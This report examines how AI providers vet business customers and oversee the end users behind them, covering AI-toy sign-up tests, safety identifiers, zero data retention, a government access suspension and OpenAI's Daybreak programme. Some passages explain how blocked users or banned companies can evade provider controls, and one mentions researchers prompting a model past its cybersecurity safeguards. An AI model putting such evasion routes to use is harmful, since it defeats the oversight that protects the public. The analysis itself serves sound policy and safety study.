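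OpenAI's age rules are more consistent across consumer and business use. Its consumer terms require users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and its business customers must not let minors use the service without such consent. OpenAI applies the rule itself in ChatGPT but relies on business customers to get consent in their own apps, and the clause doesn't specify how.

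If age rules can differ this much between a provider's own product and a customer's, a safety case can't rely on an enterprise product's end users meeting the conditions the provider sets for its own users. Age is also one of the easier conditions to define, and limiting a model to people with honest intentions would be much harder.

### What EU law adds

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also places duties on the companies in this chain, mostly concerning what they must tell each other about the model. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and it must include the model provider's acceptable use policy.

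The law therefore requires the model's provider to give its policy to the downstream provider. Article 53 doesn't require the downstream provider to impose the policy on its own users or to tell the model's provider who those users are.

Article 25 determines who carries the heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. If the small software firm turns a general chat assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. It will then have to meet the Act's requirements for such systems once they apply. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must give the provider, which is the company that builds the product, the information and technical access it needs to comply.

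The Act imposes duties on "deployers", the organisations and people that use an AI system. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a shopper who chats with the garden centre's assistant is not a deployer.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model and commits providers to answering downstream providers' requests for information, normally within 14 days. A separate chapter covers only the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. It lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure. A provider may use other measures instead, and the users it vets would ordinarily be its customers.

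Neither the two articles nor the Code imposes a general duty on providers or their customers to identify end users, but other laws require some customers to do so. Anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to identify its account holders, so the bank with 5 million app users could probably name nearly all of them. A company with a recipe app of the same size would have no such duty and might know its users only by the email addresses they chose to give.

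## What do customers declare, and does anyone check?

A provider can ask a customer whom it serves. The answer is an attestation, a formal statement by the customer about itself, its intended use or its users that the provider relies on. The software firm in the garden centre example might state that it makes chat assistants for shops and that the public will use them. As long as the statement is true and stays true, the provider would learn more about the firm's end users from it than from the rest of the contract.

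### What a business has to state

The simplest sign-up takes a few minutes. A business gives an email address and a credit card number, then ticks a box saying it has read the terms. The provider can check the address by emailing it and the card by charging it, but it takes the customer's word that it has read the terms. By ticking the box, a customer can also accept responsibility for all its end users. The customer hasn't described its product, so it has no description to update when the product changes.

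Businesses usually have to submit a form to get access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time customers must give their company name, website, industry and intended use. They also enter 0 if their intended users are internal, 1 if external or 2 if both. An internal-use-only rule depends on this distinction, which the customer declares on the form.

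AWS grants access immediately after a customer successfully submits the form. The description of the intended use can run to 8,192 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, so nobody at Anthropic could read a long one before the customer's first request. Software might screen it, and Anthropic could read it later. Declaring external users evidently doesn't block access, since AWS's sample code fills in the form that way.

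Some customers do get blocked. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a post on AWS's support forum about this "first time use" form, a customer describes an error message that the account was not authorised, with instructions to open a support case and give details of the intended use. The message included no reason, so the problem may have been the account rather than the answers.

A customer normally submits the form once. If an organisation submits it from its main AWS account, its other accounts inherit the submission. AWS's instructions don't mention submitting a new form when the product changes. Customers don't need the form if they reach Claude through "bedrock-mantle", another address their software can send requests to.

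Suppose the bank from the earlier example truthfully enters 0 when it gives Claude to its analysts. Its app team later adds the chat assistant for 5 million customers, using another AWS account in the same organisation. The new account inherits the old form, which still lists only internal users. If the bank had entered 2 from the start, the form would have stayed accurate, but Anthropic couldn't have told from it when the 5 million customers gained access, or whether they could type their own requests or only press a button.

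OpenAI asks some customers for much better evidence of who they are. Its *API Organization Verification* describes checks it may require before a customer can use certain products, features or models. A business gives its legal name and address, and may also have to provide a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant is authorised to complete the process. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk.

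Some features also require a person to verify their identity with a physical government-issued ID, and they may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone whose account OpenAI has closed to use these features under another company's name.

The business must also give accurate information about its activities or intended use, which is much harder to verify. A company register can show that a toy company exists, but not what its talking bear will discuss with a child. OpenAI's instructions don't list a separate question about end users or mention renewing verification when a product changes. A business that fails verification can keep the access it already had.

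| Route | What someone can verify | What the customer only asserts | Renewal when the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service sign-up | A working email address and payment card | That it has read the terms | Nothing to renew |
| Form for Claude on Bedrock | The payment method, and whether the website exists | Its intended use, and whether its users are internal, external or both | None mentioned |
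| OpenAI's business verification | Legal name, address, registration and the applicant's authority | Its activities or intended use | None mentioned |

Ordinary API customers don't go through the closer vetting that OpenAI applies to applicants for a few offerings, such as its Daybreak cybersecurity programme and its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

Under the checks in the table, OpenAI can verify who a customer is without learning whom that customer serves. Anthropic's form on Bedrock covers whom the customer serves but relies on the customer's word. A provider that used both checks would still need a way to notice the bank's new app.

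Even an unchecked statement has some value. It gives the provider a list of customers to look at first, and a false statement may be easier to prove than a breach of a vaguely worded policy. It probably works best on honest customers who hadn't thought about their users until asked. It does little to stop customers who intend harm, because they can lie on the form.

### The PIRG test

In March 2026, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a test of how much AI providers ask their customers. Its researchers R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich were investigating how models that providers consider unsuitable for children end up in children's toys. Landymore notes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots. These limits, like Anthropic's, apparently don't cover products that developers build with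 their models.

The researchers signed up for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc", a name meant to make it obvious that they might be planning products for children. According to their report, quoted in The Defender's *'Not for Kids'*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI "asked no substantive vetting questions" and required only a ticked box and basic information such as an email address and a credit card. Anthropic was the only one of the five companies to ask whether the product was for minors. It also asked how the researchers intended to use its models, according to Landymore.

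Press accounts differ on whether PIRG's sign-up test included Meta. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's unofficial rewrite of an NBC News report, omits Meta. The Defender quotes a passage from PIRG's own report that includes it, so the total of five companies is better supported.

Once they had access, the researchers built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone identifies the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's question didn't prevent this, but it didn't need to, because Anthropic permits products for minors. Asking lets Anthropic show customers its guidelines for such products and record which customers said yes.

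Google's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, but Google asked customers for less information. Google forbids developers from using its Gemini models in services directed at people under 18 or likely to reach them. A real version of PIRG's bear would have broken that rule, but the company's name was the only hint Google had at sign-up.

NBC also found that Anthropic required organisations to agree to extra terms on products for minors, but that developers who described themselves as individuals never saw those terms. Nobody checked the answer, so a toymaker could choose "individual" to avoid the terms. A hobbyist might also miss them by answering honestly.

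PIRG also looked for toys on sale and found, according to NBC News Clone, more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's models, five that claimed to use Google's, and some that named Anthropic or xAI. The Defender gives 20 for OpenAI and Landymore gives at least five for Google, so the accounts roughly agree. Some toys claimed to use both OpenAI and Google, so the counts overlap.

These figures count advertising claims, not confirmed customers. Some of the toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, which makes it doubtful that they used them. A toymaker has a reason to put a famous name on the box even if the toy uses a cheaper model. OpenAI and Google could check the list against their customer records, which PIRG couldn't do.

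OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. This is a reasonable defence, because PIRG's sign-up test measured what providers ask before they grant access, not what they notice afterwards. Providers had very little to notice in a prototype that took 15 minutes to build and never reached a child. But Landymore also reports OpenAI's earlier position that toymakers were responsible for keeping minors safe. If OpenAI relies on toymakers for this, it is odd that it doesn't ask customers whether they are toymakers.

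Cross told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they plan to make a product for kids. Compiling one would take one extra question. The list would miss anyone who lied, but PIRG AI Toy Inc wasn't hiding anything, and four of the five companies still didn't ask.

The test covers only self-service accounts. A business that negotiates a contract with a provider's sales staff probably has to explain its plans in more detail. OpenAI's partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, is a likely example. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, reports that the first products were to focus on families and older customers rather than children under 13. The companies had evidently discussed who the users would be before they had a product to sell.

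The published accounts also describe only one sign-up per company, and a provider may ask different questions on different pages or change its questions from month to month. *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), a campaign email from PIRG's Wisconsin group, WISPIRG, claims that AI companies do "almost no vetting" of developers. The test supports that claim for self-service accounts at four companies in early 2026.

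The subject was also child safety rather than catastrophic misuse. A provider might ignore toys and still check carefully for customers interested in pathogens. But PIRG made its purpose as easy to spot as it could, while someone planning an attack would not reveal theirs in the company name.

### FoloToy

Outsiders had already found a breach in a toy on sale. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), warned that AI toys could have disturbing conversations. One such toy was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects and discussed sex with them explicitly, according to *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025).

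OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. It told Veltman that the company had violated its policies, which forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy had accepted these policies as a condition of access. OpenAI also said that it monitors and enforces them, but it didn't say in its statement that it had noticed the problem before PIRG found it by talking to the bear.

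Outsiders can discover violations this way when anyone can buy the product. PIRG's researchers could buy the bear and ask it awkward questions. They could not have tested a private tool that a FoloToy employee had built on the same account, or an app open only to invited members. A provider that depends on outsiders to find violations will hear mostly about consumer products with recognisable brands.

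FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn the bear and its other AI products from its website and was conducting an internal safety audit. Nine days later, FoloToy announced that the bear was back on sale after a "rigorous review". The company was again vouching for its own safeguards, which had failed before, although it may well have improved them.

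In 2026, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy might have been advertising a model it didn't have. It might have opened another account under a different name, which Landymore considers quite possible given how little OpenAI asked of PIRG. It might have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though then its claim about GPT-5.1 would be false. Or it might have reached OpenAI through an intermediary platform, which would not have required a new account with OpenAI.

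No one has publicly confirmed any of these explanations. Whichever is true, OpenAI can close an account much more easily than it can keep a company out. If a new customer needs only an email address and a card to sign up, a banned customer can sign up again the same way. Returning would be harder where OpenAI requires identity verification, because the same person can't verify a second organisation.

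Kumma also shows that a company can declare who its users are without disclosing how freely they can use the model. Subodha Kumar, a professor at Temple University, told Bacon that Kumma, unlike most AI toys, used a full language model to respond freely. Other toys may combine a model with programming that avoids some subjects. A child talking to Kumma had something close to pass-through access, whereas a toy that only tells bedtime stories could be a bounded product. The makers of both toys would truthfully enter 1, for external users, on Anthropic's Bedrock form.

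A toymaker can also be wrong about its own product. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that two of seven toys, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, became sexually explicit in PIRG's November 2026 tests. Both treated the researcher as a child at first but stopped doing so over a long conversation. With the Panda, this took about 30 to 40 minutes. A company that tested the Panda for 15 minutes could have declared in good faith that it was safe for children.

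### Testing what builders make

PIRG tested a few toys by hand. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated a similar test for custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people make inside ChatGPT by writing instructions for it. Builders can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store, where OpenAI's usage policies apply. The researchers sent prompts designed to provoke violations to 782 of these chatbots and used a language model to judge the answers. They found that 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke the policies.

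The researchers chose chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where the policies set specific limits, so the rate doesn't describe the store as a whole. A chatbot also counted as non-compliant after a single bad answer, even if it handled everything else well. The researchers attributed most of the violations to the underlying models, though the builders' instructions often strengthened those models' tendencies. Many builders may not have meant to break a rule and may have assumed that ChatGPT would refuse whatever OpenAI prohibits.

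That assumption could be just as common in companies. A retailer that adds a chat assistant to its app may test whether it recommends the right lawnmower and leave the provider to handle requests about dangerous chemistry. If the provider's safety case relies on the retailer's safeguards, the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard a shopper encounters.

But the 58.7% isn't a reliable estimate for enterprise customers. Anyone with a suitable ChatGPT subscription could build a custom GPT in an afternoon and would lose little if OpenAI removed it. A company that depends on its API account has more to lose, and may have lawyers and engineers to keep it within the rules. However, OpenAI hosts custom GPTs and can inspect their instructions, while an enterprise customer runs its app on its own servers, where the provider can't inspect all of it.

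The method would apply here better than the number would. A provider could choose 100 of its customers' public apps at random and send each a set of test prompts. If none failed, the provider could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such apps would fail the same test, because if 3% would fail, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If there were 1,000 public apps, up to 30 could still fail. As with counting end users, the provider should test all of the largest apps first and sample only the rest.

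The provider would also have to repeat the test, since customers change their apps. But a test measures the app as it is that day, regardless of what the customer wrote on the sign-up form.

### When OpenAI reviewed each application

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, an early language model, developers had to join a waiting list. A developer who wanted to offer a finished application to the public then had to describe it to OpenAI and get approval. OpenAI could refuse it or ask for changes before the public could use it.

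This review covered the product as well as the company behind it. Under such a system, the bank would need one approval for its analysts' tool and another for the chat assistant in its app, so the provider would know about the 5 million new users before they arrived. The developer could still misdescribe its application or change it after approval, but it would have to make a specific false statement about the product.

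OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards made wider access possible. A year later, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said in a policy notice that it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. This moved the main check from before launch to after it, which is roughly the defence OpenAI offered when PIRG published its test.

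Growth must have made the reviews harder, though the notice didn't say they had become too much work. OpenAI counted a little over 300 applications built on GPT-3 in March 2021. If a review took two hours, 300 of them would keep one person busy for about 15 weeks. Lovable users start 200,000 new projects a day. If only one in a hundred had an AI feature, reviewing those at the same pace would take 500 people working eight hours a day.

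Reviewing only the riskier products would be far easier. Bacon cites a count of 1,500 AI toymakers in China. If each made one toy, and each toy took a full working day to review, six people could finish in about a year. The real number of toys is surely different, and many run on Chinese models that an American provider doesn't control. Even so, the cost of review alone doesn't explain why a provider would ask a toymaker no questions.

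Amazon has since introduced a check of this kind. After new tests by NBC News and PIRG in late 2026, it announced that brands selling AI toys on its site "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", as TechSpot reports in *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Amazon's approval doesn't cover toys sold elsewhere or chatbots on websites. Two states have gone further. According to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*, New York has passed a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, and California has passed a four-year moratorium on making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16.

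## Can the provider see or block the people behind a customer?

OpenAI replaced its review of each application with monitoring, but a model is hard to monitor once a customer has built it into its own product. If 50 people misuse the chat assistant in a bank's app, the provider receives their requests as part of the bank's traffic, among millions of questions about mortgages and lost cards.

OpenAI's main tool for this is the safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the customer attaches to that user's requests. It lets OpenAI tell a customer's users apart without knowing who they are.

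### How a safety identifier works

The customer makes the codes. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing each person's username or email address so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. The same address always produces the same code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user. If people can try a product without logging in, the customer can send a session ID instead, which usually lasts only as long as the visit.

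The customer's server then adds the code to every request. An app that offers both typed chat and live voice may have to do this twice, because the codes don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs.

OpenAI's classifiers sort incoming requests by risk, a process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs a further check, and it withholds the answer if the user fails. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's code, and every later GPT-5 request with that code returns an error. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

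The customer can also lose its own access. If its traffic repeatedly reaches a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the risky requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation from using GPT-5.

OpenAI has a similar process for models it rates as "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that sends no identifiers for its end users may temporarily lose access for everyone it serves. If it sends one for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and human review. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

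Suppose the bank's app has 5 million users and sends 10 million requests in a week, and OpenAI's classifiers flag 500 of them. If each request carries a user identifier, OpenAI can see whether 500 people each sent one flagged request, as students or crime novelists might, or 50 people each sent ten. In the second case, it can block those 50 users. Without identifiers, OpenAI can't easily tell the two cases apart, so it has to tolerate the 50, refuse the flagged requests one by one, or cut off all 5 million users, most of whom use the app for ordinary banking.

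### What a block leaves open

OpenAI describes safety identifiers as "recommended but not required". The threat of an organisation-wide suspension gives customers a good reason to use them, but a customer could reasonably wait until the first warning email to add them. OpenAI's guidance doesn't include a figure for how many customers send identifiers. A safety case that relied on identifiers would need a usage figure, preferably the share of requests that include one rather than the share of customers that send them.

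OpenAI also has no obvious way to confirm that each code belongs to one person. A careless customer might send the same code for everybody, which is little better than sending none, or generate a new code for every visit, so that no user builds up a history.

A block applies to the code, so the person can come back with a different one. OpenAI therefore tells customers to stop blocked users from opening a new account. It suggests generally requiring people to register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

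The same block by OpenAI can be hard or easy to evade, depending on how the customer identifies its users. Someone blocked from the bank's app would need a second bank account in another name, which means forging documents or recruiting an accomplice. If the garden centre lets shoppers chat without signing in, a blocked shopper may only have to clear her browser's cookies to get a new session ID.

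The block probably doesn't apply to her in another company's app either, since each company makes its own codes. If two apps hashed the same email address in the same way, OpenAI could in principle match the results, but its instructions don't require customers to use a common method.

Mistaken blocks are awkward to fix. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a chemistry teacher who triggers a false alarm depends on the customer to give her a new one. A customer could also give a new identifier to a dangerous user it wanted to keep because they were profitable, and OpenAI would receive an unfamiliar identifier in both cases.

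### Blocking the request instead

A provider can also judge a request without knowing who sent it. Anthropic can receive a code for an end user, as in the garden centre example, but the safeguard it emphasises most for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, checks the content of conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that detect potentially harmful cybersecurity requests or answers during a conversation. When they block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

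Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, the classifiers are more likely to block disguised harmful requests, but also ordinary ones, such as a programmer asking for help with a bug.

This kind of filter works the same way on a shopper four companies removed from Anthropic as on someone with an Anthropic account. The customer doesn't have to cooperate, and a blocked person gains nothing by opening a new account.

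The filter can't settle cases that depend on who is asking. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask the model to find weaknesses in the same medical software, in nearly the same words. Anthropic blocks such requests on Fable 5 and offers a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to selected organisations. The user's identity therefore matters again, at least for requests the filter would otherwise stop.

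### When the provider keeps no records

Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. They often have good reasons. A law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a manufacturer may not want a copy of its designs on another company's servers.

Under zero data retention, the provider still processes each request, so it can run a classifier as the request arrives, but it can't go back and read earlier requests. Suppose someone asks ten questions over three weeks, each harmless alone, whose answers together amount to instructions for an attack. If the tenth triggers an alarm and the provider has kept 30 days of records, an investigator can read the other nine. Without those records, the investigator has at most the tenth. The provider also can't search last week's traffic for people who used a trick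 it discovered today.

OpenAI partly makes up for this by acting on single requests. A customer with zero data retention may get an error as soon as a request looks suspicious, sometimes halfway through an answer. OpenAI can still limit an identifier or a whole organisation after enough suspicious activity, so it evidently keeps some count of flagged requests without storing their content.

The table shows what a provider can do under each combination. In every row, it can also refuse a dangerous request as it arrives.

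| Arrangement | Can it connect one person's requests? | Can it reread earlier requests? | Smallest unit it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept, identifiers sent | Yes | Yes, until it deletes them | One code |
| Records kept, no identifiers | Only from clues in the text | Yes, until it deletes them | The whole customer |
| Zero data retention, identifiers sent | Only through counts of flagged requests | No | One code |
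| Zero data retention, no identifiers | No | No | The whole customer |

Anthropic decided that Fable 5 was too capable to offer under the arrangements in the bottom half of this table, so it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic wanted the data so that it could study jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and stop the ones that succeed.

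On 14 September 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that customers had objected to the new policy. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, had reportedly pressed Anthropic for irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

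The report presents the dispute as one about intellectual property. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, had barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, and the chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, but some companies were evidently still concerned.

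Palantir's reported demand would matter more for oversight of end users than Booz Allen's ban. The ban applied to Booz Allen's own employees, but Palantir would be offering the model to other organisations, so one guarantee could remove Anthropic's records for all of them. An irrevocable guarantee would also prevent Anthropic from requiring additional records when it releases a more capable model, as it did in June.

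Zero data retention binds the provider, but the customer can still keep its own records, as Lovable does when its logging is on. A provider could grant zero data retention only to customers that promise to keep logs and hand over the relevant part after an alarm. The provider would then depend on customers to investigate their own users, which may work well with a careful company and badly with one that would rather not find misuse.

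### The order to exclude foreign nationals

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government in effect tested how well Anthropic could separate one group of users from the rest. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department issued the order. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic.

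Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that evening. In its statement that day, the company said only that the "net effect" of the order was that it had to do this to ensure compliance, and didn't mention any difficulty in working out who was foreign.

That explanation appeared in the press before Anthropic published its fuller account. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, written while Fable 5 was still unavailable, reports Anthropic as saying that it could not separate out foreign nationals at scale in real time. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately and that "we had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This supports most of the press explanation, but only as a claim about speed, since Anthropic didn't say that it could never have sorted its users.

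A safety identifier, such as a hashed email address, would not have helped. It shows that two requests came from the same person, but not that person's nationality.

Anthropic would have needed citizenship information from its customers, some of which could have supplied it far more easily than others. The bank could probably have checked its 500 analysts against its employment records within a few days. Checking its 5 million app users would have been harder, because a bank can verify a customer's identity without necessarily recording every citizenship the customer holds. The garden centre would have had to ask shoppers for a passport before answering even routine questions, such as how to store weedkiller.

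Customers would have taken a risk by ignoring the people they served indirectly. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that compliance went beyond people who logged in to the provider's own service. It could also cover requests through the API, models inside a company's tools, and foreign employees or contractors who used those tools without choosing the model themselves.

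Mythos 5 is the more surprising case because it had never been available to the public. Anthropic had given it only to a small number of trusted partners it had chosen for Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. It still switched the model off for all of them, which suggests that vetting the organisations hadn't given Anthropic a usable list of the nationalities of the people inside them. Anthropic may also have been cautious because an error would have broken an export control and the order arrived at the end of a Friday.

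Anthropic also had to work through other companies on the cloud marketplaces. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for users in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which cites Reuters.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Anthropic, quoted by TechTarget, described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

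In its account of the return, Anthropic described a better filter but no new way to check nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this one technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests.

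So within about two weeks, Anthropic could change what end users were able to do with the model, however they reached it, although on the evening of 12 June it had not been able to single out one group of them. Nationality is especially hard to check, and Anthropic apparently couldn't verify it even for people who had accounts directly with the company. A provider might find it easier to single out users by something its customers already record, such as whether a user is an employee.

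In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called Fable 5 a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It didn't say how many of them were Anthropic's direct users, how many used a customer's product, or how many had tried the model in its first three days.

### A toymaker OpenAI couldn't find

A provider can suspend a redeployer only if it knows the redeployer is using its model. OpenAI could act against FoloToy because FoloToy had an account. It was less sure whether Alilo, whose AI bunny had also discussed sexual subjects with PIRG's researchers, was using its model.

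Alilo's toy bunny, sold on Amazon for children aged three and up, "purports to be powered by" GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told Ars Technica that the company had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether the toymaker was sending traffic through its API (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*).

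As with FoloToy, the claim about the model may have been false, or Alilo may have had an account under another name or bought the bunny's software from a company that had an account. If Alilo bought the software, OpenAI could have been supplying the bunny's answers while truthfully saying that it had no relationship with Alilo.

A search for the toymaker's domain could miss requests sent through an intermediary, because they would come from the intermediary's servers with its key. OpenAI could instead buy a bunny, say an unusual sentence to it, and look for that sentence in OpenAI's API traffic. If the sentence appeared, the API key would identify the account behind the toy. If it didn't, the toy might run on another company's model, or its requests might go through a cloud service or a customer with zero data retention, leaving OpenAI nothing to search afterwards.

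OpenAI would have had little reason to do any of this if Alilo had never named the model.

### Removing Cursor

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI models, was easy for OpenAI to find because its maker, Anysphere, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years under a custom contract. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

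Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. It proposed to shut off Cursor's access 76 days later, on 12 November, and would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, this was the longest notice the contract allowed, and OpenAI chose it to spare developers.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, but it didn't accuse Cursor's users of anything. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI also wanted to be sure customers would use Astra, its most capable model, within its terms.

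It could act on these doubts because the contract let it cancel for a limited period after a change of owner. Such a clause is useful to a provider that relies on knowing its customers, because a check at sign-up covers the company only as it was then. A sale can put the same app and users under an owner the provider would have refused.

Developers would still have had ways to use OpenAI's models after the removal. They could have entered their own OpenAI API key in Cursor's settings to keep using the models for chat and some of Cursor's coding tasks, or installed OpenAI's coding extension, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). International Business Times reports that they could also have sent requests through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. A developer's use of their own key might even have improved oversight, since OpenAI would then have had an account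 for someone it had previously reached only through Cursor.

Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic.

OpenAI didn't remove Cursor in the end. It temporarily extended access past 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the product Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers, and OpenAI said it had also improved its own safeguards. The agreement also makes Astra available to Grok Build's users, which the August notice had ruled out.

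OpenAI may have obtained the terms it wanted, in which case its threat did some good. The reported terms cover how the models and their outputs may be used, but Reuters mentions no new check on the developers who use Grok Build. Those developers had expected to lose OpenAI's older models and instead got access to its most capable one, even though OpenAI had said in August that it could not trust Grok Build's owner to follow its rules.

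## Can a provider simply forbid redeployment?

OpenAI agreed to let Grok Build offer Astra to outside developers, but it requires most customers to keep its specialised cybersecurity models for their own staff, the same internal-use-only rule as in the bank example. It supplies those models through a programme called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber.

Filters that stop attackers also stop defenders who ask for the same thing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Daybreak lowers those rates for people OpenAI has approved. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. If an approved customer passed the model on, the verification would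 not cover the new users.

### Who can join Daybreak

OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers. Under Daybreak Blue, several general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, refuse fewer requests for help with defensive work like analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds cybersecurity models that can help with penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Only Red reduces refusals on Astra.

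All Red customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a physical device they use to sign in. They can't apply for Red. A lone researcher who couldn't sign an enterprise-only contract can therefore apply for Blue. Companies can't pass Blue on to their customers, even if they have millions of them.

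An organisation fills in a form about its security work and the account it plans to use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company called Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI decides which tier the business qualifies for. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* says that customers using Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock also need approval.

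### Which rules software enforces

OpenAI says that approval doesn't allow "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access for third-party customers or external users". Proxying means forwarding other people's requests through one's own account, and embedding means building the model into a product. Together, these bans rule out every way an ordinary API customer may serve the public.

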